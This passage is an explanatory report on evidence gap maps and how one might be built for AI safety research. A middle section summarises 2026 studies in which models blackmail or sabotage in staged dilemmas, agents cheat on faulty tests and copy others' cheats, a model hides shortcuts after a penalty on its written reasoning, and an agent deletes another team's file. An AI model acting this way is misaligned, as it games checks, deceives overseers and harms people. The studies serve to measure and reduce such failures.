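# Evidence gap maps for AI safety: what they show about under-studied risks, and how reliable AI-extracted causal claims are

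## How an evidence gap map is made and read

An evidence gap map is a grid that shows what researchers have studied on a topic and what they have left out. Its rows usually list interventions, such as policies, programmes or treatments. Its columns list outcomes, the things an intervention might change. Researchers search the literature, place every study they find in the cell for its intervention and outcome, and look at which cells fill up and which stay empty. Development agencies and health researchers have used such grids to decide what to fund next, and researchers have more recently proposed one for AI safety.

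*Evidence and gap maps* (Saran and White, 2018) traces the practice back to 2003, when a research centre at Yale and the EPPI-Centre in London each published an early map. The familiar grid came from the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds and collects studies of development programmes. 3ie made its first map in 2010, on the effects of agricultural programmes on health and nutrition, and *Evidence Gap Maps* (Snilstveit, Vojtkova and colleagues, 2013) set out the method. Users can now click on a cell to open the studies in it. The maps in 3ie's online catalogue, *Evidence gap maps*, range from one on anaemia with 2,268 studies to one on transparency in the extractive industries with 20. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) gave the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social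 policy, written rules for making the maps.

### From a scope to a grid

A team making an evidence gap map first defines its scope under five headings, known as PICOS: population, intervention, comparison, outcome and study design. A team mapping road safety might include studies of drivers in any country and of measures meant to slow or train them, compared with roads or drivers without the measure, with speed and injuries as the outcomes. The choice of study designs strongly affects which gaps the map appears to show. *Evidence Gap Maps as a Tool for Evidence-Informed Decision-Making* (Acosta, Kang and Shisler, 2025), a method note from the Inter-American Development Bank, advises including only designs that can support a causal conclusion, such as randomised experiments, and leaving out descriptive and qualitative work. A cell in such a map can therefore be empty even if there are many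 interview studies on the subject.

The next step is to design the framework, the set of rows and columns. White and colleagues consider this the most important step and often the hardest. They ask for broad categories that together cover the whole scope and do not overlap, ideally in a grid of 20 to 25 rows by 20 to 25 columns. They also ask for a dictionary that defines each label and gives an example study. The people a team consults tend to want narrower categories, because each wants to see their own programme named.

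The number of gaps in a map depends partly on how finely its makers divide the subject, because broad categories are less likely to be empty. Suppose a map holds 300 studies and each fills two cells, which makes 600 entries. If those entries fell at random in a grid of 25 rows and 25 columns, about 38 per cent of the 625 cells (e to the power of −600/625) would stay empty, even if no one had neglected any topic. If the same headings were merged into five rows and five columns, the average cell would hold 24 entries and almost certainly none would be empty.

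The team then runs its search terms through several databases, adds reports that never appeared in a journal (the "grey literature"), checks reference lists and looks through registers of ongoing studies. Because a map covers a whole sector, there are many records to screen. White and colleagues estimate 15,000 to 30,000, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a typical systematic review.

Reviewers then screen the records, first by title and abstract and then by full text, ideally with two people judging each record. Acosta and colleagues describe this process for a map of transport policy. Their search returned nearly 39,000 records. Software scored records for similarity, people checked the doubtful matches, and about 4,000 duplicates were removed. The team screened the titles and abstracts of about 6,000 records and used such decisions to train a classifier, a program that estimates whether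 a record is relevant. Two people read the full text of about 2,500 records, and roughly 900 were kept. These figures suggest that about 29,000 records were excluded on the classifier's estimate alone. That is probably a sensible use of labour, but it means that whether a cell is empty depends partly on the classifier. Acosta and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on too few studies often accepts irrelevant records and rejects relevant ones.

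Coding places each study in its cell. Coders follow written rules to record the intervention, outcomes, country, design and similar features, but usually not whether the intervention worked. White (2021), in *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture*, lists double coding, in which two people code each included study, among the principles of the method. Practice is looser. Snilstveit and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that they had not consistently had two people screen each study for 3ie's maps. Acosta and colleagues suggest training coders on batches of about 50 studies until they reach 85 per cent reliability, then letting each team decide whether to continue in pairs.

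The next step is quality appraisal, which many teams do only in part. 3ie uses a checklist to rate confidence in the systematic reviews in its maps as high, medium or low, but it does not rate the primary studies (the original experiments and evaluations). According to Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues (2017) in *3ie evidence gap maps*, this is because a detailed appraisal takes two to four hours per study and needs advanced statistical skills. For 900 studies, that is 1,800 to 3,600 hours, or one to two years of full-time work for one person. White and colleagues recommend appraising everything but do not require it.

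Finally, software draws the grid. Each cell holds bubbles, which are larger where there are more studies. Primary studies are grey, and reviews are in traffic-light colours that show their confidence ratings. Users can filter the map to show, for example, only randomised experiments or only studies from Asia. Making a map usually takes six to twelve months.

### Reading a small grid

This example is a small map of road safety measures, with invented numbers. Each cell gives the number of primary studies, then the number of systematic reviews and the age of the newest review.

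| | Knowledge of traffic law | Driving speed | Injuries and deaths | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | 0 studies, 0 reviews | 12 studies, 1 review (2 years) | 15 studies, 2 reviews (1 year) | 2 studies, 0 reviews |
| Driver education | 6 studies, 1 review (3 years) | 4 studies, 0 reviews | 11 studies, 1 review (9 years) | 0 studies, 0 reviews |
| Road humps | 0 studies, 0 reviews | 8 studies, 1 review (3 years) | 6 studies, 1 review (2 years) | 1 study, 0 reviews |

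The cell for speed cameras and injuries has many studies and a recent review of them. The cell for driver education and cost is a primary gap, which 3ie calls an absolute gap, because nobody has published a study there. Driver education and injuries is a synthesis gap. It has eleven studies, but the only review is nine years old, and 3ie treats a review as out of date after four years. That cell needs a new review more than a twelfth study. Driver education and speed, with four studies, is a borderline case. 3ie's definition uses the phrase "few or no" studies without giving a number, so each team has to set its own cutoff.

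The entries in this grid add up to 65, but there may be fewer studies, because a study that measured two outcomes is entered twice. If 20 studies were entered twice and the rest once, there would be 45 studies. White and colleagues therefore advise printing the total number of studies on the map. They also point out that one project can produce many papers. In their map of homelessness, a single trial of housing for homeless people in five Canadian cities accounts for around 20 of the "primary studies".

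The full cell does not show that speed cameras prevent injuries, because all fifteen studies might have found no effect or used a weak design. Colouring the cell by how many studies found a benefit would be "vote counting", which Acosta and colleagues warn against because it ignores the quality of the studies, the differences between them and their statistical significance. Suppose ten small studies each estimate that cameras cut injuries by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. No single result is statistically significant (10 divided by 8 is 1.25, and the usual threshold is 1.96), so none of the ten counts as finding a benefit. Pooling the studies reduces the standard error to 8/√10, about 2.5 points, which puts the estimate nearly four standard errors from zero. Vote counting can also suggest a benefit that does not exist, when many studies share the same flaw.

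Some organisations consider results when defining a gap. Saran and White report that SBU, Sweden's agency for health technology assessment, defines a gap as a topic with no good systematic review, or one where good reviews leave the effect uncertain. Even the fullest cell in the grid could therefore be a gap under SBU's definition, but not under 3ie's, which is based on coverage, the number of studies and reviews on a topic.

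### Reviews, scoping reviews and clustered maps

A systematic review covers one cell of such a grid, or a few. Reviewers search for and screen studies much as map-makers do, then extract the size of each effect, judge how far to trust each study, and combine the findings. A scoping review addresses a question about as broad as a map's, but *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps* (Khalil, Welch and colleagues, 2025) notes that scoping reviews tend to extract more from each paper, including findings and recommendations, whereas mapping reviews mostly record categories from a framework.

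The meaning of "evidence map" varies between sources. *Understanding Evidence Maps and Evidence Gap Maps*, a brief by Villalba that the Inter-American Development Bank published in June 2026, uses the term for a chart in which a bubble's position shows the average size of an effect. Saran and White use it for the whole family of maps, most of which show no effects at all. Readers therefore need to check what the bubbles represent before interpreting a map.

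Another kind of map has clusters of papers instead of rows and columns. A program groups papers that cite each other or use similar words, and the mapmakers then name the groups. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used such a map in 2022 to study AI safety research. It had grouped publications from several large databases into clusters by their citations and drawn the clusters according to the strength of the links between them. It then looked for clusters related to three technical areas: robustness (keeping systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding the inner workings of a model) and reward learning (having a system learn what its objective should be). This let CSET track how those clusters had grown and which countries were active in them.

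That map could not have been used to find a missing topic, because clusters form only from existing papers. The white space between clusters reflects weak citation links and the way the program laid out the page, not a missing topic. A gap map can show an empty cell because its makers define the rows and columns before sorting the studies. However, they must think of the right categories in advance, and a cluster map may well reveal a line of work that they would have missed.

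### Why a cell can be empty

A cell can be empty for at least five reasons, and only one of them is that nobody has done the research. Villalba is therefore too quick to describe empty cells as pointing to clear priorities for future research.

A gap in the map sometimes means that nobody has studied the question, and map-makers intend such gaps to guide new research. A 3ie map of agricultural risk, for example, found little evidence on how to get farmers to take up crop insurance. Snilstveit and colleagues reported in 2017 that 3ie then funded 14 studies on the question with British aid money.

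An empty cell can also mean that the search missed relevant studies or that the inclusion rules excluded them. 3ie (2018) surveyed existing maps and found that most search for both published and unpublished work, but that a majority restrict what they include by date, language or publication type. It is hard to say in general how much a narrow search misses. Snilstveit and colleagues cite a test from a medical mapping project in which a simple search returned far fewer records than a highly sensitive one but missed no important reference. A simple search would probably do worse in a field with a less settled vocabulary, such as AI safety, where CSET lists "trustworthy", "responsible", "beneficial", "friendly" and "ethical" AI among the terms in use. A map also omits studies published after its search date, and Saran and White consider a map less useful for setting research priorities once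 it is more than two or three years old.

A third possibility is that the study is in another cell of the map. A city may open a light rail line and subsidise fares at the same time. If coders enter the evaluation under rail alone, a reader looking for evidence on fares won't find it. If they enter it under both, the map shows two entries, although the researchers tested only the combination. The team behind the transport map made separate rows for combined programmes. Acosta and colleagues acknowledge that a catch-all row can also hide evidence, because users cannot tell which interventions the studies cover.

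Some completed work also goes unpublished, perhaps because the result was disappointing or a company kept it private. In fields that have registers of planned and ongoing studies, some of this work can be found there.

Last, a cell may be empty because the combination makes no sense. In the grid above, nobody has studied how road humps affect drivers' knowledge of traffic law, and there is no reason to. The combination of speed cameras and knowledge of the law is more arguable, since a fine might teach a driver what the limit was. A grid includes every combination of row and column, so some are bound to make no sense, and people who know the subject have to pick them out.

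Readers need the protocol (the plan written before the search), the search terms and the coding dictionary to tell these cases apart. These are often missing. Khalil and colleagues found in earlier work that more than 70 per cent of mapping reviews did not include a protocol. Even if a cell is empty because nobody has done the research, it may not deserve a study. White and colleagues expect funders to consider the map alongside their own priorities.

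### Measuring whether the sorting is right

Researchers can measure how often studies are missed or misplaced by comparing the map with a reference standard, which is a set of answers treated as correct. These answers usually come from careful coding by people who know the field. Checking every study this way would defeat the purpose of any shortcut, so people normally code a smaller validation sample and estimate the error rates from that.

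Suppose a coder, human or machine, sorts 1,000 studies, of which 50 concern driver education according to the reference standard. The coder puts 60 studies in the driver education row, and 40 of them belong there.

- **Precision** is the share of assigned studies that are correct: 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent.
- **Recall** is the share of the studies really there that the coder found: 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Medical researchers call it sensitivity.
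- **Specificity** is the share of studies that do not belong in the row and that the coder kept out of it. There are 950 of these, the coder wrongly let in 20, and 930 out of 950 is 98 per cent.

A third of the studies in the row do not belong there, despite the 98 per cent specificity. Specificity is almost always high when a category is rare, because most studies fall outside it, and in a grid with hundreds of cells nearly every category is rare. The map will show empty cells where studies exist if recall is low, and hide real gaps if precision is low.

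Where no reference standard exists, teams often report how far two coders agree. Raw agreement has the same weakness as specificity. Say two coders each decide whether 100 studies concern driver education. Both answer yes for 5 and no for 80, and they disagree about 15. They agree on 85 per cent, the figure that Acosta and colleagues set for trainees. But if one coder answered yes 12 times and the other 13 times, they would have agreed on about 78 per cent by chance alone (0.12 × 0.13 for yes plus 0.88 × 0.87 for no). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

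κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. For these two coders, kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31, which is poor. If each coder had answered yes for half the studies, the same 85 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Neither percentage agreement nor kappa measures accuracy, since two coders trained on the same bad rule can agree and both be wrong.

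## A gap map for AI safety: the proposal, and a trial with published experiments

The idea of making such maps for AI safety comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to use evidence to decide how to do good. The post, *Towards evidence gap maps for AI safety*, discusses whether gap maps could help people in the field set research priorities, allocate money and plan policy. It includes a mock-up of a gap map on interventions that alter the rate of AI progress.

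The mock-up has 13 rows, including taxation, research funding, sanctions, treaties and military intervention. Its three columns, which the author offers as possible indicators of AI progress, are data, algorithms and compute (the computing power used to train and run models). Each of the 39 cells is marked L, M or H for low, moderate or high certainty. The author made up these ratings without reviewing the literature, so the only H, for the effect of education and workforce development on data, does not reflect actual evidence.

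The letters come from GRADE, a system that health researchers use to rate how sure they are of an estimated effect. "Low" means the true effect might differ markedly from the estimate, and "high" means the raters are confident the two are similar. Raters lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results or signs that some studies went unpublished.

The mock-up mixes certainty with coverage. A reader who wants to know where research is missing needs the number of studies in each cell. An L could stand for one study or for thirty weak ones, and since every cell has a letter, the map doesn't show where studies are missing. It would also be slow to fill in with real ratings, because rating an effect under GRADE takes most of the work of a systematic review. Yet the author recommends gap maps partly because they are quicker to make than systematic reviews. It would be better to print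 the number of studies in every cell and add a certainty rating only where a review already exists.

A commenter on the post thought that gap maps work when a field's basic ideas are settled enough for people to agree on what outcomes interventions should produce, and that it was unclear what those outcomes would be for AI safety. In the mock-up, for example, subsidies would presumably speed up AI progress and sanctions would slow it down, but people who worry about AI disagree about which they want, and neither outcome is a measure of safety. The commenter still liked the idea and suggested starting with maps at the level of "has anyone done this yet?"

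### A finished map of AI and equity

At least one team has finished a map about the risks of AI. The EPPI Centre's *AI and equity*, made with the Campbell Collaboration, went online in January 2024. It avoids the commenter's problem because both of its axes are topics, so there are no categories of results to agree on. One axis is the area in which people apply or study AI, such as health or computer science, and the other is the kind of equity issue, such as gender or race.

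The team found 34,541 records in 19 databases and removed 8,485 duplicates. GPT-4 screened the remaining 26,056, kept 6,628 and sorted them into categories. People then checked samples of its work and estimated that the screening had a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 100 per cent, which implies that it missed about 350 relevant records (6,628 ÷ 0.95 − 6,628). Of the sorted records they checked, 86 per cent had no errors and 12 per cent had only minor ones.

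In November 2024 the team reran the searches, found 10,380 newer records and had a later model, GPT-4o, screen and sort everything again. The team reports on the page for the updated map, the EPPI Centre's *Artificial intelligence and equity*, that 13 of the 175 records it checked did not belong in the map. It calls this a specificity of 93 per cent, but the figure is precision, the share of records in the map that belong there (162 out of 175). Calculating specificity would require knowing how many irrelevant records GPT-4o had correctly kept out. Five of the 162 had no abstract. Of the other 157, 141 were completely correct, and four had no equity code, so a user browsing by equity issue would not find them.

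The records are very unevenly spread. In an early version with 5,914 records, 3,395 concerned general bias in computer science and 1,582 concerned health, while many marginalised groups had hardly any. There were fewer than 50 systematic or scoping reviews, mostly about gender or race, so much of the map is probably a synthesis gap. Because the fullest cells made the others hard to tell apart on the screen, the EPPI Centre published a second version without computer science, the topic of mitigating bias and the general category "bias".

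This map shows that a team can sort a large and fast-growing literature on AI into a usable grid. It does not show which ways of reducing bias researchers have tested, because it has no rows for interventions.

### Five publications in a small grid

The grid below sorts five publications from 2026 by intervention (rows) and outcome (columns). It is only an illustration, and because the five were picked by hand, an empty cell is not evidence of a gap in the field. The grid is useful for showing the decisions needed to place each publication.

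**Training on ethical advice.** *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of training models made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it did so in 22 per cent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more of these examples. Training on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The study goes in the row for training and the column for harmful acts in staged situations. It also tested training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs,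 which a finer framework would put in a separate row.

**Training methods found by AI agents.** Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models. The agents proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, looked at its benchmark scores and tried again. The best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 82 per cent for deception and 26 per cent for sycophancy. The treatments are kinds of training, and automation is only how the team found them, though a coder who read only the title might add a row for automated research. The paper gets four entries: power seeking under harmful acts, reward hacking under cheating, deception under deception, and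 the other seven failures together in a catch-all column, where a user could easily miss them.

**Warnings among agents.** *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, whose plans were fixed in advance. AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The grid includes the paper for the remedies it tested, but leaves out this main finding because seeing a cheat is a cause of the problem, not a proposed remedy. In networks of 256 agents, 12 per cent cheated after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30 per cent when they stayed silent.

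**A penalty on written reasoning.** *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The grid lists this result only under concealment. If it were listed under cheating, a reader might mistake the 61 per cent fall for a success, although the model did not necessarily take fewer shortcuts. A team that accepted only planned experiments would leave the study out.

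The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, an AI security startup. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show what prevents cheating. Most map-makers would exclude the tracker because it tests no intervention, but here it has a separate row at the bottom of the map.

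| | Harmful acts in staged situations | Cheating on tasks | Deception or concealment | Other failures | Harm to people in real use | Catastrophic loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on new data | Kutasov and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | – | – |
| Penalties on written reasoning | – | – | Dragan and Popa (unplanned) | – | – | – |
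| Warnings, labels and reviews among agents | – | Vaid | – | – | – | – |
| Prompts meant to prevent the failure | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| *No intervention: how often it happens* | – | Gray Swan | – | – | – | – |

Six of the 24 cells in the four intervention rows are filled. They hold seven entries from four studies, and four of those entries come from Chen and colleagues.

The row for prompts is empty only because of the five publications chosen for the grid. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested whether prompts that give a model more or less information about a possible cheat can stop it from cheating on coding tasks. A systematic search would probably have found that paper and filled the cell.

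Two columns are empty for other reasons. Researchers could measure harm in real use, although it is harder than running a benchmark. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. A language model rated 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't include a test of any remedy. But a developer could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users and compare how many such reports each half makes.

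No experiment can fill the last column. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that researchers cannot ethically test a system to failure when the failure could be a catastrophe for civilisation. The column would stay empty however much funders spent, so a reader could mistake it for a neglected topic. The column could also wrongly look covered if a coder copied a source's own heading. Gray Swan lists its cheating benchmark under "loss of control", but one of the incidents behind the benchmark, according to Faisal, involved an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using.

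### Good experiments on one model at a time

AI safety suits a gap map better than development policy does in one respect. Development researchers often cannot assign a policy at random, so many of their studies leave cause and effect in doubt. An AI researcher can run the same model hundreds of times and change a single line of text. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the cheat had been accepted. Some also saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. That line reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, with 168 agents in each group. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points (the square root of 0.96 × 0.04/168 + 0.68 × 0.32/168), which puts the effect about seven standard errors from zero. This overstates the precision somewhat, because many agents worked on the same problems, but there is little doubt that the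 line caused the drop.

However, those agents were all copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, as were about 80 per cent of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's paper. An experiment on copies of one model has a sample size of one when the question is about AI models in general.

The results differ between models. Vaid found that seeing a single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44 to 96 per cent in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This resistance does not seem to hold across Anthropic's models, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

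Chen and colleagues tested transfer directly by applying the winning methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains held up. The largest had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by the standards of 2026. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. This is better evidence that the approach works on large models, but it is again a single case.

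A result may also not hold for the same model in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the company's blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

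3ie's coders record the country of each study in its gap maps so that users can filter by region. Coders of AI studies could similarly record the model, its version and the test. A user who filtered for a current model would then see how few of the filled cells apply to it.

### Tests that stand in for harm

Every outcome in the filled cells is a stand-in for real-world harm. A model that blackmails a fictional engineer has hurt nobody, and an agent that passes a faulty test has only broken a rule in an experiment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem for arguments that an AI system is safe, which often rest on proxy measures or on comparison with an uncertified existing system.

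Medical trials also use proxies. A trial may measure blood pressure when doctors care about strokes, which is reasonable if lowering blood pressure reliably prevents strokes. In AI, the link between a proxy and the outcome it stands for is less certain, and training can break it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. A coder would still enter this experiment in the grid as a study of training and harmful acts, alongside the advice training that did better on an audit.

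The risk is greater when agents search for whatever raises a score. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such runs and reports that the metrics often failed to capture the intent of the task and that the models sometimes cheated openly. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, tested the winning methods in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and excluded the 2.4 per cent of runs in which they detected cheating. Their results therefore deserve more trust than a score on a single benchmark. A map could record such checks for each study, so that users could filter for results that held up on a test the researchers had not optimised for.

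### Old models and scattered publications

Evidence about AI models can go out of date because the models change, whereas a drug tested in 2010 is the same molecule today. Most of the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, published in May 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, and by November Vaid was testing Claude Opus 5.5. Kutasov and colleagues had a good reason to use older models, which were trained on text from before the blackmail test was published and so could not recognise it. The cleanest evidence on a published test may therefore come from models that are going out of use. Lee and colleagues add that organisations often build on a model that another company maintains and can change without notice, so even a study of nominally the same model may no longer apply.

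A map of such studies would also go out of date quickly. Saran and White's limit of two or three years is long for this field. All five publications in the grid appeared between May and December 2026, so a team that searched in April and took eight months to finish would have missed all of them. When the equity map's team repeated its searches after less than a year, it found new records equal to 30 per cent of the original total.

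It is also hard to know where to search. Kutasov and colleagues published on an Anthropic blog, Dragan and Popa on Google's blog, and Gray Swan on its own website. A search limited to scholarly databases could miss all three. Other evidence is in system cards, the long documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the alignment assessment begins on page 90, after chapters on weapons, hacking and manipulation. Someone screening titles would see one report on one model, but it may contain several studies that belong in different cells.

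Web pages also change, and different accounts of a result may not match. Chen and colleagues' chart shows that the best method closed 82 per cent of the gap for deception, while Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the same research, gives 85 per cent. The two figures may be averages over different runs. A map team would need to keep dated copies and have a rule for which version to use.

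Hand-compiled surveys can reach some of this material, but they have their own bias. Arb Research says it tried to include early-stage research in its survey of AI safety work, but mostly captured work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

A company also has little reason to announce that a safeguard did nothing, and Google could have chosen not to disclose its accident. Navaie lists weak incentives for reporting negative results among the features of mainstream AI research that do not suit safety work. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With ten papers and one coder, this is a rough estimate, and the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

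Two of the studies in the grid do report failures. Vaid describes remedies that failed, such as a note from an honest agent placed above its code. With the note, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without it. Chen and colleagues plotted the score of every method their agents proposed, about 1,660, including the failures. Still, both studies in the training row come from Anthropic and report success. This could be because training works well, or because developers mostly publish the training that worked.

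### Mapping what has been tested

The commenter's suggestion avoids some of these problems. To map what people have tested, coders only have to agree that an experiment compared agents that received warnings with agents that did not, and that it counted cheating. To map effects, they would also have to agree that passing a faulty test is a good measure of danger and that the result will hold for next year's models. They would also have to put results on a common scale, and it is hard to see how anyone could combine Vaid's rates of cheating on programming problems with Chen and colleagues' gains on reward-hacking benchmarks.

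Even the simpler map needs some agreement, since its makers have to choose the columns before they sort anything. But the disputes are smaller, and a coding dictionary can settle most of them. For example, it could include rules that a penalty on written reasoning counts under concealment, and that a benchmark goes in the column for what it measures, regardless of how its developers label it.

A funder considering a study of prompts that discourage cheating would find the paper by Roth and colleagues in the map and could read it before paying for another study. The funder would still have to find out whether the prompts worked, and whether they would work on a newer model.

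## Counts of AI safety papers by topic and by kind of evidence

Two recent studies sorted large numbers of AI safety papers by topic, which gives some idea of where a gap map of the field would be full and where it would be nearly empty. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from leading companies and universities and concluded that few of them deal with AI in everyday use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counted papers at ten academic conferences and also recorded what kind of evidence each one used.

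### Papers from five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a free database of research, which the team searched for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers by Anthropic, so the team added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, excluding system cards.

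To find the safety papers, the team first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "control" and "evaluation". About half of the papers passed. An OpenAI model then classified 1,178 of these as being about making AI safer or more reliable, and assigned each to one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment (making a model behave as people intend), ethics and bias, interpretability, privacy and security, policy, the safety of AI agents, and risks after deployment.

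Each paper could go in only one category, and the model placed some oddly. It put several papers on sycophancy or persuasiveness under alignment, although the team's definition of deployment risks includes both subjects. The preprint does not compare the model's sorting with human coding, so readers cannot tell its precision or recall. It is also unclear which model did the sorting, because the preprint gives o3-mini in one place and o4-mini or 4o-mini in others. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), has the same totals.

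Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the team divided each paper among its authors' institutions. A company with two of a paper's four authors was credited with half a paper. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers, of which 255 were on safety, and the universities produced 3,578, of which 438 were on safety.

The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, and both topics grew quickly. The companies published little on policy, AI agents or risks after deployment, and most research on ethics and bias came from universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. They may be right, but a count of papers cannot show why a company chose its topics.

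The choice of institutions affects these results. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, or 63 per cent, so the results for "corporate" research largely reflect its work. Meta's 64 papers are probably an undercount, because the team did not collect research from Meta's website. Universities outside the United States, government institutes and non-profit research groups appear only as co-authors.

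The team also compared citations, which averaged 78 per paper for the companies and 22 for the universities. Citations measure attention, not quality, and a single missing paper can change the counts a lot. The data lack the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, while all of OpenAI's other papers together have 17,709.

### What the figure of 4 per cent measures

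In the study, only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' deal with high-risk uses of AI in the real world. These figures come from a separate search of titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas: medicine, misinformation, accuracy, finance, disclosure, behaviour, commerce and copyright. The search matched 67 of the companies' papers and 217 of the universities'.

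The 4 per cent is a share of all the companies' research on generative AI, most of which has nothing to do with safety. In *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of the study, the same researchers described the figure as a share of the companies' safety research and wrote that the other 96 per cent stopped at concerns before deployment. Their data do not support that. The researchers report what share of the matching papers counted as safety research, from 18 per cent in finance to 94 per cent in copyright. If those percentages hold for the companies, about 32 of their matching papers are safety papers. That is 12 per cent of the companies' 255 safety papers, which is still low but nearly three times the published figure.

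A keyword match also shows only that a paper mentions something. A paper that tests how often a model makes things up on a benchmark matches "hallucinations", although no customer was involved, while a study of programmers using an AI assistant at work might not match any keyword. In a rougher check, the team had two AI models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and estimated that 15 to 35 per cent of them dealt substantively with deployment. Both models left many papers unclassified. The share of safety research that concerns deployed systems is therefore uncertain and could be several times 4 per cent.

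Comparisons between the universities and the companies are more trustworthy, since the faults of a word list probably affect both similarly. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation. If the companies had given the subject the same share of their output, they would have published about 23, but they published 8. In medicine the figures were 53 and 9.

The search found very few papers from anyone in some areas, with only 5 on copyright and 22 on behaviour. According to Strauss and colleagues, none of the behaviour papers covers addiction or the relationships that people form with chatbots. These are good candidates for primary gaps, but confirming them would require a proper search. The word list for behaviour includes "addictive" but no term such as "companion" or "attachment", so the search would have missed many papers on relationships.

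Some of the missing research may also exist inside the companies. They hold records of how people use their products and what goes wrong, which outsiders seldom see. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cited a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. They recommended giving outside researchers controlled access to companies' usage records.

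### Papers from ten conferences

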